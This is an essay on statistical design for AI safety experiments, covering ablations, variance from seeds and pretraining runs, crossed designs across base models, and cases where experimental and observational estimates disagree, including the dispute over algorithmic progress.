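Removing one component at a time can be especially misleading when components do the same job. Suppose a model trained on two similar safety datasets gives harmful answers 5% of the time. Removing either one raises the rate to 6%, and removing both raises it to 20%. Judging by the 1-point effect of each single removal, someone might conclude that neither dataset is worth keeping, yet adding either one alone would lower the rate by 14 points. Components that only work together produce the opposite error, because each looks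 useless when added alone and essential when removed.

Many studies add components one after another, which is cheaper than testing every combination. Maini and colleagues did this with their pretraining data and measured the attack success rate after fine-tuning on maths:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents plus rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6% |
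| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education texts | 20.0% |

The rise to 43.8% is a reason for caution about filtering, at least for this kind of safety. Maini and colleagues think a model that never sees unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. They got a better result by rewriting such material with explanations of its harms than by deleting it.

The later steps are harder to interpret. Maini and colleagues say that moral education "brings the largest gain", but that step lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues. The order of the steps could also affect both figures. The team made the moral education texts by rewriting refusal dialogues, so the two datasets probably overlap in what they teach. If the team had added the moral education texts first, that step might have produced much of the reduction attributed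 to the dialogues.

Combinations can also differ in the attacks they withstand. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering together with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and circuit breaking prevented that. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking but not filtering. The combination did best across the range of attacks, although nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied information at once. An experiment with only one of these attacks would have made one of the components look unnecessary.

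In a full factorial design, the number of arms doubles with each component, so five components need 32. If each arm took as much compute as a run by Tice and colleagues, the full set would take about 640,000 H100 hours, before any repeats with new seeds. A full factorial is more realistic for post-training components on a small model. For a large model, a developer may have to settle for a few arms chosen to fit the decision. If it is considering dropping a component from its current recipe, the most useful extra arm is that recipe without the component.

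## Does a result on one base model hold for another?

A fixed-base ablation measures how well a safety method worked on one base model. The developer's next release will probably use a new base model, and other companies already have their own. Whether the result holds for those models depends on how much they differ from the one tested and on whether those differences change the method's effect.

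### Two pretraining runs on the same data

Chang and colleagues measured how much of a model's behaviour under jailbreaks comes from its pretraining run. They used 75 base models with 1 billion parameters from DataDecide, a public suite, with three seeds for each of 25 data recipes (pretraining corpora that differ in sources, filtering and mixing). They gave each base model the same safety post-training two separate times, changing only the order of the training examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier marked which answers were refusals.

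Every model therefore had a non-refusal rate for every prompt. The team correlated these rates between pairs of models and corrected for the noise of having only 20 answers per prompt:

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two assistants built on one base model fail on nearly the same prompts. Their failures overlap noticeably less when their base models come from different pretraining runs on the same data, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. This order of overlap held in all 25 data recipes. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

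Pretraining again from the same seed doesn't recreate the base model. When the team repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, models from the three runs had an average correlation of only 0.844, because small differences in how the chips do arithmetic build up during training. Researchers who want to share a base model therefore need the saved checkpoint.

Those correlations show which prompts a model fails on, but a safety benchmark usually reports how often it fails overall. For the overall rate, the data recipe mattered more:

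| Source of variation in the overall rate | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The post-training seed can matter here despite the 0.984 correlation because a model that complies slightly more often on every prompt has a higher overall rate but the same pattern across prompts. The intervals are wide, and the variance split quite differently under a second classifier, into 23%, 49% and 28%. The evidence doesn't settle whether the data or the run matters more, but the run's share was large under both classifiers.

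A study that trains one model on each of two corpora can easily rank the corpora wrongly. When Chang and colleagues compared one model from each of two data recipes, the two models ranked in the opposite order to their recipes' six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

The team concluded that its comparison of runs also holds only when the post-training recipe stays the same. For one data recipe, it replaced the safety examples with the same number from other public datasets. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data had a correlation of only 0.558, although the team had predicted more than 0.811.

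### What sharing a base model removes

We can use these shares to estimate how much noise a shared base model removes. Suppose harmful-response rates vary across models with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a variance of 100. The data recipe then contributes 49, the pretraining run 32 and the post-training seed 19. Suppose also that the contributions add up. When we subtract one model's rate from another's, the contributions they share cancel, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the remaining variances, counted once for each model. For two models that share only a data recipe, that variance is 2 × (32 + 19) = 102, so the standard deviation is about 10 points.

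The last column of the table applies this to the running example. Assuming a normal distribution, it gives the chance that the second model looks at least 5 points safer when the method has no effect.

| Comparison | Variance of the difference | Standard deviation | Chance of a 5-point drop by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different recipes and runs | 200 | 14 points | 36% |
| Same recipe, different runs | 102 | 10 points | 31% |
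| Same base model, one seed per arm | 38 | 6 points | 21% |
| Same base model, four seeds per arm | 9.5 | 3 points | 5% |

A 5-point gap between two unrelated models is weak evidence that a method worked. Even on a shared base model, a single pair of runs would show a 5-point drop by chance about one time in five.

The 10-point figure is an assumption. The standard deviation among Chang and colleagues' models was about 5 points, and using that instead would halve every standard deviation in the table. But their models all had the same architecture and post-training recipe, and commercial models differ in both. Successive releases from one company may be more alike than two models drawn at random.

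Both arms start from the same base model, so its own contribution to safety cancels out of the difference between them. If that model is 8 points safer than average, both arms are 8 points safer and the difference is unchanged. But if the method works unusually well on that model, the difference includes the extra effect. Training more copies of the same base model won't reveal this, because the researchers would still have measured the effect on only one base model.

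### More base models, more seeds or more prompts?

Chang and colleagues give a formula for the error in estimating a data recipe's average rate from B base models with K post-training seeds each:

standard error² = σ_B² / B + σ_P² / (B × K)

Here σ_B, the standard deviation between base models from the same recipe, was 2.7 points, and σ_P, the standard deviation between post-training seeds, was 2.1. The error is 3.44 points with one base model and one seed. Training one base model with four seeds reduces it to 2.93, while training two base models with one seed each reduces it to 2.43 with half as many post-training runs. Extra seeds shrink only the σ_P term, so the error with a single base model cannot fall below 2.7 points.

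More prompts would help even less. The noise from sampling answers, which the formula includes in σ_P, was only 0.15 points. Removing it would lower the one-model error of 3.44 points by less than 0.01. More prompts help when a test is small. With 100 prompts and a true harmful-response rate of 13%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 3.4 points. Once a test has thousands of prompts, almost all the remaining error comes from having trained too few models.

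Published confidence intervals often leave this error out. *SafeEvo* (2026) compared a method that updates only the parameters it links to refusal with a control that updates the same number of randomly chosen parameters. The method lowered the attack success rate by 14.8 points more than the control on Llama-3-8B, 8.5 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 7.2 on Mistral-7B. All three 95% intervals exclude zero, but they come from resampling prompts, so they don't include variation between training seeds. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 2.4 to 7.0 points for the individual arms (the method or the control on one model). A reduction on all three models is good evidence that the method helps, but the difference between 14.8 and 7.2 could partly be chance.

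An ablation needs a slightly different formula because it estimates a difference between arms. Let σ_τ be the standard deviation of the method's true effect across base models. If researchers train both arms on B base models with K seeds per arm, then

standard error² of the average effect = σ_τ² / B + 2σ_P² / (B × K)

The term for differences in the base models' own safety drops out, and the factor of 2 appears because each arm has its own seed noise. Suppose σ_τ is 5 points and σ_P² is 19, as in the table above. With eight training runs, the standard error of the average effect is 5.9 points for one base model with four seeds per arm, and 4.0 points for four base models with one seed per arm. A standards body that wants the average effect should therefore spread its runs over several base models. A developer that only wants to know the effect on its own base model should use all eight runs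 on that model, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for that effect.

### When the effect depends on the starting point

The calculation of what a shared base model removes assumed that contributions are additive. Under that assumption, a method that lowers one model's rate of harmful answers by 3 percentage points lowers every model's rate by 3 points, which is impossible for a model that gives harmful answers only 2% of the time.

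Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested whether preference training works better when the examples run from easy to hard. The control arm trained on the same examples in random order. The team applied both versions to three models from which others had stripped the built-in safety training, and then to the original models with their safety training intact. These are the harmful-response rates averaged over three benchmarks:

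| Model | Stripped: random order | Stripped: easy to hard | Original: random order | Original: easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22.2% | 13.9% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.1% | 13.3% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10.3% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

The easy-to-hard order lowered the rate by about 8, 25 and 8 points on the stripped models, but by about 1 point or less on the original models. This is a ceiling effect, because the original models already refuse almost everything in the test and have almost no room to improve.

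Kumar and colleagues interpret the second result as confirmation that their method also helps models with existing safety training. The figures are compatible with that, but they come from one run per arm, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. Finding no gain on the original models wouldn't have been strong evidence against the method either. A harder test, on which the control arm still fails fairly often, would be more informative.

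Expressing the gains as percentages of the control arm's rate helps to compare models with different starting points, but it can change the ranking. Qwen3-8B had the largest reduction in percentage points, but Yi-1.5-9B had the largest relative reduction, at 75%, compared with 65% for Qwen3-8B and 37% for Llama-3-8B. Relative reductions are also unstable when rates are near zero. On one benchmark, the original Qwen3-8B went from 0.2% harmful answers to none, a 100% reduction that probably reflects a single answer.

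The starting model can also affect the result of training in ways that its test scores don't show. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took two copies of a partly pretrained model and trained one on ordinary web text and the other on safety-related text for their last 500 million tokens. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following. They then gave both copies the same preference training, which wasn't about safety. Refusal fell by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 points in the safety-text copy.

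This gap is far larger than the variation across the three seeds. It nearly disappeared when the final 500 million tokens were a tiny fraction of pretraining, so it may not occur in fully trained models. Still, a developer can't assume that two models with similar scores will respond alike to further training.

The effect of the safety-data swap by Chang and colleagues also varied across data recipes. With the new safety data, the average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts fell by about 24 points for one recipe, but by only 16 and 14 for two others. All three started near 50%, so a ceiling effect can't explain the difference.

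The variation can be much larger. In the EMERGE benchmark of Domingues and colleagues, the same harmful datasets barely affected one model and strongly affected another. Model size didn't explain the differences. Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest average shift, at 0.306, while Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B were almost identical, at 0.217 and 0.220. Depending on the model, someone who tested only one of the eight could have concluded that the datasets were harmless or very dangerous.

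### The same method at several sizes

Researchers often test a method on a small model because they can't afford to retrain a large one. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls this the proxy approach. The experiment can show that the method caused an effect on the small model, but not that the effect will be the same on the large one. Checking that requires at least some experiments at the larger size.

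*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a method that seems to carry over well across model sizes. The method adds reflections on safety to the pretraining data. In a comparison with safety post-training alone, on models with 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, it had the lowest attack success rate at every size, though even the largest of these models is small by current standards. On the related task of classifying content as safe or unsafe, the models with only safety post-training improved quickly with size and closed part of the gap.

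Kumar and colleagues found that the easy-to-hard method reduced the rate of harmful answers more in larger models, by 1.6 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B, 13 on Qwen3-4B and 29 on Qwen3-8B. Models trained in the easy-to-hard order gave harmful answers 2% to 8% of the time at every size, so the effect grew because the control arm got worse as the models got larger. At 1.7 billion parameters, the control arm's rate must have been below 10%, which left little room for any method to improve on it. The team used one seed for these runs. In its main experiment, the control arm's rate on one benchmark had a standard deviation of 10 points over three seeds for Qwen3-8B, so the 29-point reduction is a rough figure.

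A method can also work at one model size but not reliably at others. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from picking up bad habits from flawed training data. Late in pretraining, they taught a base model that unsafe behaviour belongs to a special context, marked by a made-up word. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice inside that context and tested it outside that context. On a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, this lowered the rate of dangerous advice by 31.5 points and of broader bad behaviour by about 20, compared with fine-tuning on the same advice without the method.

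The results did not carry over robustly to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the method is sensitive to its training settings. If so, it might work at those sizes with different settings, but a developer who copied the published ones could not count on the same results.

Harmful side effects can also vary between model families. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that fine-tuning meant to prevent jailbreaks made them more successful. This also happened on models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, and Gemma models were affected most. The paper suggests architecture as the likely reason, but the three families tested differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this.

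### What breadth offers

An ablation on one base model has B = 1, so it provides no information about σ_τ, however carefully the researchers match the arms. A regression over 50 released models includes many pretraining runs, data recipes and companies, which is a good argument for cross-model regression. König and colleagues also credit such studies with providing evidence at the size people care about, which a small experiment can't do.

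Comparing released models covers more base models, but the estimates are noisier and more open to bias. If two unrelated models typically differ by 14 points, a simple comparison needs about 32 treated and 32 untreated models to bring the standard error down to 2.5 points. On one shared base model, about six runs per arm would give the same standard error, but only for the effect on that base model. The 64 models would also have to be unrelated, and any bias from confounders would remain.

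König and colleagues point out that pooling over families also averages out the differences between families that a broad sample was supposed to reveal. To find out whether a method works better in one family than another, the researcher has to add a separate term for each family, and there are rarely enough models per family to estimate these terms well.

### Every arm on every base model

In a crossed design, researchers choose several base models and train control and treated versions of each, ideally with more than one seed. Because every base model gets both treatments, a safer base model can't make the method look better. Researchers can also see how much the effect varies across base models.

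Suppose the developer in the running example tests its method on its own new base model and on three open ones:

| Base model | Control arm | Treated arm | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 13% | 10% | −3 |
| Open model 1 | 22% | 12% | −10 |
| Open model 2 | 6% | 5% | −1 |
| Open model 3 | 15% | 13% | −2 |
| Average | 14% | 10% | −4 |

An experiment on only one of these base models could have produced an estimate anywhere from −1 to −10 points, depending on which one it used. A comparison of released models could have been even further off. If only the developer and the maker of open model 2, which have the two safest base models, had adopted the method, the treated releases would average 7.5% and the untreated ones 18.5%. The apparent effect would be −11 points, which is larger than the true effect on any of the four base models.

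Four base models are too few to estimate the average effect precisely. If they are a random sample of a wider population and effects are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for the average effect runs from −10.5 to +2.5 points. The interval includes zero even though the method helped on all four, because one large effect makes the variation hard to estimate. A prediction for a fifth base model would be even less certain.

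Researchers can avoid much of the computing needed to repeat an experiment on other base models by downloading open ones instead of pretraining their own. At 1 billion parameters, Chang and colleagues used about 745 hours of computing on H200 chips for one pretraining run and about 30 for each post-training run. At that size, testing two arms on four base models with three seeds each would take 24 post-training runs, or about 720 hours, slightly less than a single pretraining run.

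Researchers have already used versions of this design. The smallest is in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which fine-tuned each of two pretrained models on its own instruction data and on the other's to test whether cognitive biases followed the pretrained model or the data. The biases mostly followed the pretrained model. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned six models in many languages, with three seeds for each combination, and evaluated more than 350 models in all.

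A team with a fixed budget often has to choose between testing more models and training each with more seeds. *SHARD* (2026) tested a safety method on seven models and reports that retraining them all with several seeds was not feasible. Instead, the team took two of the trained models and sampled their answers five times. The team acknowledges that this measures how much results vary between samples, but not between training runs.

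EMERGE made a similar choice, with one seed for each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset. Each model's average is fairly stable because it covers 13 training runs. But if one dataset affects one model unusually strongly, researchers can't tell from a single run whether the model and dataset interact or the seed caused the result. *DEPART* (2026), a statistical study of language models across many languages, left the most detailed interaction out of its statistical model because it also had only one observation per combination. Even two seeds per combination would let researchers estimate the seed noise and subtract it from the variation in effects.

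Researchers can treat each base model's effect as a draw from a common distribution (a random effect). This gives an average effect and an estimate of σ_τ, and it pulls noisy estimates for individual base models towards the average. They can also plot these effects against the control arm's harmful-response rate. In the invented table, the method lowers that rate by 10 points for the least safe model and 1 point for the safest, which suggests that most of the variation comes from how much room each model had to improve.

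A crossed design supports conclusions only about base models like the ones in it. Most researchers can use only open models, which may differ from the ones inside commercial products. Four sizes of Qwen are also less informative than four unrelated models. Researchers also have to decide whether to keep the method's settings the same on every base model or tune them for each one. Fixed settings show how the method performs as published, while separate tuning shows what it can achieve with more work, provided the control arm gets the same amount of tuning.

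## What happens when both designs address the same question?

When an experiment and a regression estimate the same effect, researchers can use the experiment to check the regression. The best-known check comes from labour economics. In the 1970s, an American programme called the National Supported Work Demonstration gave temporary jobs and counselling to people who had struggled to find work. Its administrators chose participants at random from the qualified applicants, and comparing them with the applicants who weren't chosen showed that the programme raised men's yearly earnings by $886. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, then replaced this control group with men from national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have to. With one survey and adjustments for age, schooling and race, the programme appeared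 to cut earnings by $8,067. Adjusting for every recorded variable, including past earnings, reduced the apparent loss to $1,228, but the estimate still had the wrong sign. For women, one comparison group closely matched the participants in background and past earnings and passed the usual statistical checks, yet it gave an estimate about $2,100 above the experimental figure of $851.

### A controlled pair and a released pair

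Yuan and colleagues came close to applying both designs to the same safety method. In a controlled experiment, they compared OpenAI's safe-completion training with an equal amount of refusal training, using a setup like that of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They also compared two released models, o3, which OpenAI had trained with refusals, and GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained with safe completions. The released models also differ in architecture, training data and overall capability.

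The second pair is a comparison of two released models, not a regression. With only two models, researchers can't adjust for capability or any other confounder, so the comparison is open to the same confounding as a regression but can't correct for any of it.

For the human evaluation, three to five reviewers compared each pair's answers to prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from a random sample of 2,000. They rated each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) by their own judgement, without seeing OpenAI's content policy. Answers that scored 2 or more counted as safe.

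| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe, controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 3 points |
| Answers rated safe, released pair | 85% | 90% | 5 points |
| Average rating, controlled pair | 2.513 | 2.573 | 0.060 |
| Average rating, released pair | 2.461 | 2.589 | 0.128 |

The share of clearly unsafe answers (those rated 0) fell by 33% in the controlled pair and by 50% in the released pair. The average rating, which is less affected by rounding, improved 47% as much in the controlled pair as in the released pair, so someone who compared only the released models would have credited the new training with about twice the effect the experiment found.

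The two pairs gave similar results on helpfulness. In the controlled pair, reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time. In the released pair, the figures were 56% and 32%.

The safety results for the released and controlled models differ most on openly malicious prompts. An automatic grader rated GPT-5 Thinking 10 percentage points safer than o3 on these prompts, but rated the controlled models roughly level. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the released pair also improved clearly in safety, while the controlled pair improved only in helpfulness.

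The other changes in GPT-5 Thinking may have made it safer on their own, in which case the released comparison counts their benefit as part of the method's effect. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that safe-completion training is especially well suited to stronger models. If the method adds 3 points on any model, the other changes contributed 2 of the 5 points in the released pair, but if it adds 5 points on GPT-5 Thinking, they contributed nothing overall. The data don't show which explanation is right, because neither pair includes a version of GPT-5 Thinking with refusal training.

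The two safe-completion models had similar average ratings, 2.573 and 2.589, while the refusal-trained models were further apart, at 2.513 and 2.461. About three quarters of the extra gain in the released pair therefore comes from o3's lower starting point. Both starting models had refusal training, so something other than the new method must explain the difference between them. This suggests confounding but doesn't establish it. A stronger refusal-trained model may give more usable help when it makes a mistake, which would leave the new method more to fix. Reviewers also rated the pairs in separate side-by-side comparisons, so a model's score may have depended partly on which model appeared beside it.

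For malicious prompts, confounding seems the more likely explanation. Refusal is usually a safe response to such a prompt, and refusal training already teaches it directly, so it isn't obvious why a stronger model would need safe completions to improve by 10 points. An effect that grows with capability is more plausible on dual-use prompts, where the model has to judge how much detail it can safely give.

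Chance could also account for some of the difference. Yuan and colleagues don't report repeating the controlled training with other seeds, so each arm appears to be a single run. The gain in average rating is significant at p < 0.001, but that test covers variation between ratings, not between training runs. In the 1-billion-parameter models of Chang and colleagues, changing only the post-training seed gave a standard deviation of 2.1 points. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 3 points, as large as the controlled gain. OpenAI's models may well vary less, but checking this would require repeated runs.

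The most direct way to settle the question would be to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking on refusals as a control. A cheaper option is a crossed design that applies both kinds of training to each of several base models of increasing capability. If the gain rose steadily with capability, the explanation Yuan and colleagues prefer would become much more credible.

### Web data and truthfulness

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, started with a regression and then ran experiments to test what it suggested. They collected design details and benchmark scores for 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They found that models that tended to write web-like text scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model resists common misconceptions.

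The web-like text stands in for training data because many developers don't publish their full data mix. The team had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and used another model to sort them into web text, code, books and other categories. For models with a published mix, the web share of these texts had a correlation of 0.916 with the web share of the training data.

The regression combined many small decision trees, which can capture curved relationships and interactions that a straight line would miss. It has no single coefficient like t in the earlier equation, so Liu and colleagues calculated how much each feature raised or lowered a model's predicted score. With model size and amount of data alone, the typical error in predicting TruthfulQA scores was 2.75 points, and the extra features reduced it to 2.29. The extra features therefore help predict the scores, but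 this doesn't show that changing the web share would change the scores, because a developer that uses less web data may also choose its remaining data more carefully.

To test the link directly, the team trained three models with 460 million parameters on different mixes from Dolma, a public collection of text. They varied the share of web data and kept the other sources in the same proportions to one another. They worried that differences in accuracy would be too small to detect, so they also measured a loss that falls as a model more strongly prefers the best true answer to the best false one.

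| Share of web data | TruthfulQA accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.86% | 0.2363 |
| 50% | 28.40% | 0.2342 |
| 90% | 28.03% | 0.2462 |

Accuracy fell as the web share rose, as the regression predicted. But the total drop was 0.83 points, about 7 of the test's 817 questions, and the limited number of questions gives each model's score a standard error of about 1.6 points. Even if web data made no difference, three models would fall in the predicted order one time in six. The model with 50% web data did best on the loss, which the team had added as the more sensitive measure. The published settings list only one seed.

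Liu and colleagues say the runs largely validated their predictions but also call the evidence preliminary, which is the better description of the web result. A failed prediction would also have been weak evidence, because each model stopped about a tenth of the way through its planned training. TruthfulQA scores also seem to fall and then rise as models get larger, so an effect at 460 million parameters might look different at 70 billion.

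The experiments on code were more informative. In the regression, 15% to 25% code in the training data had appeared to be a good compromise between programming and language tasks. When the team raised the share of code from 10% to 20%, the loss on a programming test fell from 1.533 to 1.350. It fell only to 1.331 at 25% and stayed there at 30%. The loss on a test of predicting the last word of a passage rose slightly, from 3.406 at 10% code to 3.426 at 25%. These results fit that range well. The regression estimate of the best share for language tasks alone was around 8%, but the experiments did not test this because their lowest share was 10%.

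Both experiments used small models and little data. The code experiment still gave useful evidence because changing the amount of code had a large effect. The web data experiment gave very little because any effect was too small to distinguish from noise. Liu and colleagues are right that causal claims from their regression need experiments, but those experiments also have to be large enough to detect the effect.

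### The dispute over training efficiency

The widest gap between the two designs comes from research on capabilities. Developers now need much less computing power to reach a given level of performance than they did ten years ago, but researchers disagree about how much less. A 10-fold gain in training efficiency means that a newer method needs a tenth of the computing power to match an older one.

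Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the gain from about 231 models and their scores on predicting text. Leaving out a constant, their equation is

L = (A / N^α) e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

L is the model's prediction error (its loss), N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, Y is its publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. A, B and the four exponents α, β, α_year and β_year come from fitting the equation to the data. Y serves the same purpose as T in the safety regression. If newer models have a lower loss than older ones with the same N and D, the equation attributes the difference to better algorithms, which here include better data.

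The computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending a similar rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive and never observed a gain that large in their data. The extrapolation is also very uncertain, because small differences in a yearly rate compound. Over nine years, the ends of the interval give gains of about 17 million-fold and 190-fold.

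In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dated the same 22,000-fold gain to 2012–2023 and looked for it by experiment. They took a small Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. For each change, they measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same loss. The modern way of encoding word positions cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original method, and the modern optimizer cut it by a factor of 1.67 compared with a simpler one. Most of the modern components they tested gave less than a 2-fold gain.

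The experiments also compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold. The regression's figure was still 290 times as large.

### Why the separate gains don't multiply

The 7.9-fold figure comes from testing all the changes together. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from the separate tests, they got a 21.7-fold gain. For the changes made after the first Transformers, the product was 3.55-fold, but the gain measured when they were tested together was only 1.33-fold.

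They explain this by comparing it to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine may run worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, an old component may do more damage in a modern network than it did in its original network, so removing components one at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

The size of this interaction is uncertain. The figures 7.9 and 1.33 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 5.9 for the whole change and 2.7 for the later changes. The product is too high either way, but comparing individual runs makes the discrepancy much smaller for the later changes.

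Gains from separate safety experiments can't simply be added up because they can overlap, as the gains from filtering and from added documents did in Tice and colleagues' work.

### Gains that grow with scale

Multiplying the separate gains only makes the ablations look larger, so interactions can't explain why the ablations found so much less than the regression. Gundlach and colleagues think the main reason is scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, all under 30 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each kind:

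L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the computing power used in training, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as computing power grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times less computing power the Transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with C. That factor grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it becomes about 1.9 times as large with every 10-fold increase in C.

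A small experiment would miss most of this advantage, however carefully researchers matched its arms. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 levels of computing power and estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers. Dividing computing power better between model size and data added a factor of 3.7, and improvements that don't depend on scale added a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, and the regression's figure is 6.5 times higher. The early and modern Transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent, so the later changes seem to help about equally at every scale tested.

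This reconstruction extends the curves far beyond the models the team trained, so it isn't a purely experimental result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the fitted loss at small scale fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The factor of 3.7 also assumes that developers followed the published rules for dividing their computing power, which they may not have done. The range of 485 to 35,860 and the interval from the regression are both so wide that uncertainty could easily explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap.

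The two designs still give different answers about where the gain came from. In another version of their equation, Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer was worth a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The 352-fold estimate is far outside that interval. Their equation assumes the Transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale, so it can't represent an advantage that grows with computing power, as the experiments suggest. Because newer models also used more computing power, the equation could attribute much of that growth to general progress over time. A funder who wanted to know whether progress comes from many small improvements or a few large ones would get very different answers from the two studies, even if they agreed on the total.

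The rate of progress also depends on what researchers compare the new models with. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of ever larger modern models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary modern Transformers.

### Companies choose their own computing budgets

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies another problem with the regression. The equation treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms, but some are ahead of others. A company can also use small experiments to find out how good its algorithms are before it decides how large a model to train. Algorithm quality is then an omitted variable that affects both the loss and the amount of data.

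The bias could go in either direction. If the companies with the best algorithms also gather the most data, the regression attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data and underestimates progress. If a company with better algorithms can lead the market with less data, the regression overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when better algorithms went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with less (−0.5). The exact figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed algorithms vary between companies.

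Some evidence suggests that the regression overestimates progress in data efficiency. The exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithms fixed but only about 0.04 in the regression. The yearly growth in data efficiency is β_year / β, so if β is nine times too small and β_year is correct, the estimated growth is nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

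The correction seems too strong if taken literally. Because the gains compound, dividing the yearly growth rate by nine for both data and model size would shrink a 22,000-fold gain to about 3-fold, which is less than the gain measured in the small-scale ablations alone. The gap between 0.04 and 0.37 is a good reason to distrust the regression's exact figure but doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

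In a second observational study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They estimated efficiency gains that were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. That agreement makes it less likely that the earlier result came from an odd choice of test. But companies chose the computing budgets of these models too, so the new estimate could have the same bias. Whitfill recommends experiments, or regressions that use changes in computing budgets unrelated to the quality of a company's algorithms.

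### Finding the fault

When the designs disagree, the experiment deserves more trust if it was run under the conditions the question is about. It was reasonable to trust the job-training experiment, which had tested the real programme on the people it was meant for. An ablation on a small model doesn't have this advantage when the question is about a large one. In the dispute over efficiency, the ablations may have been accurate at small scale but a poor guide to the gains at large scale, while the regression probably attributed to the passage of time gains that depended on computing power.

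If the two studies disagree, researchers should check that both estimate the same quantity before looking for an error. The effect on one base model can differ from the average effect across many, even when both studies are correct. If the quantities match, repeating the ablation at several scales and with several seeds can show whether its result was due to small scale or chance.

Agreement between the two designs can also mislead, because an average can be about right even when many of the estimates behind it are badly wrong. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalysed the job-training data with modern techniques, using a group of men with longer earnings records. The experimental estimate for this group was $1,794, and several techniques came close to it with one of the surveys as the comparison group. However, one technique that closely matched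 the average gave effects from −$5,667 to $7,102 for men with different characteristics, while the experimental estimates ranged only from −$236 to $3,817.

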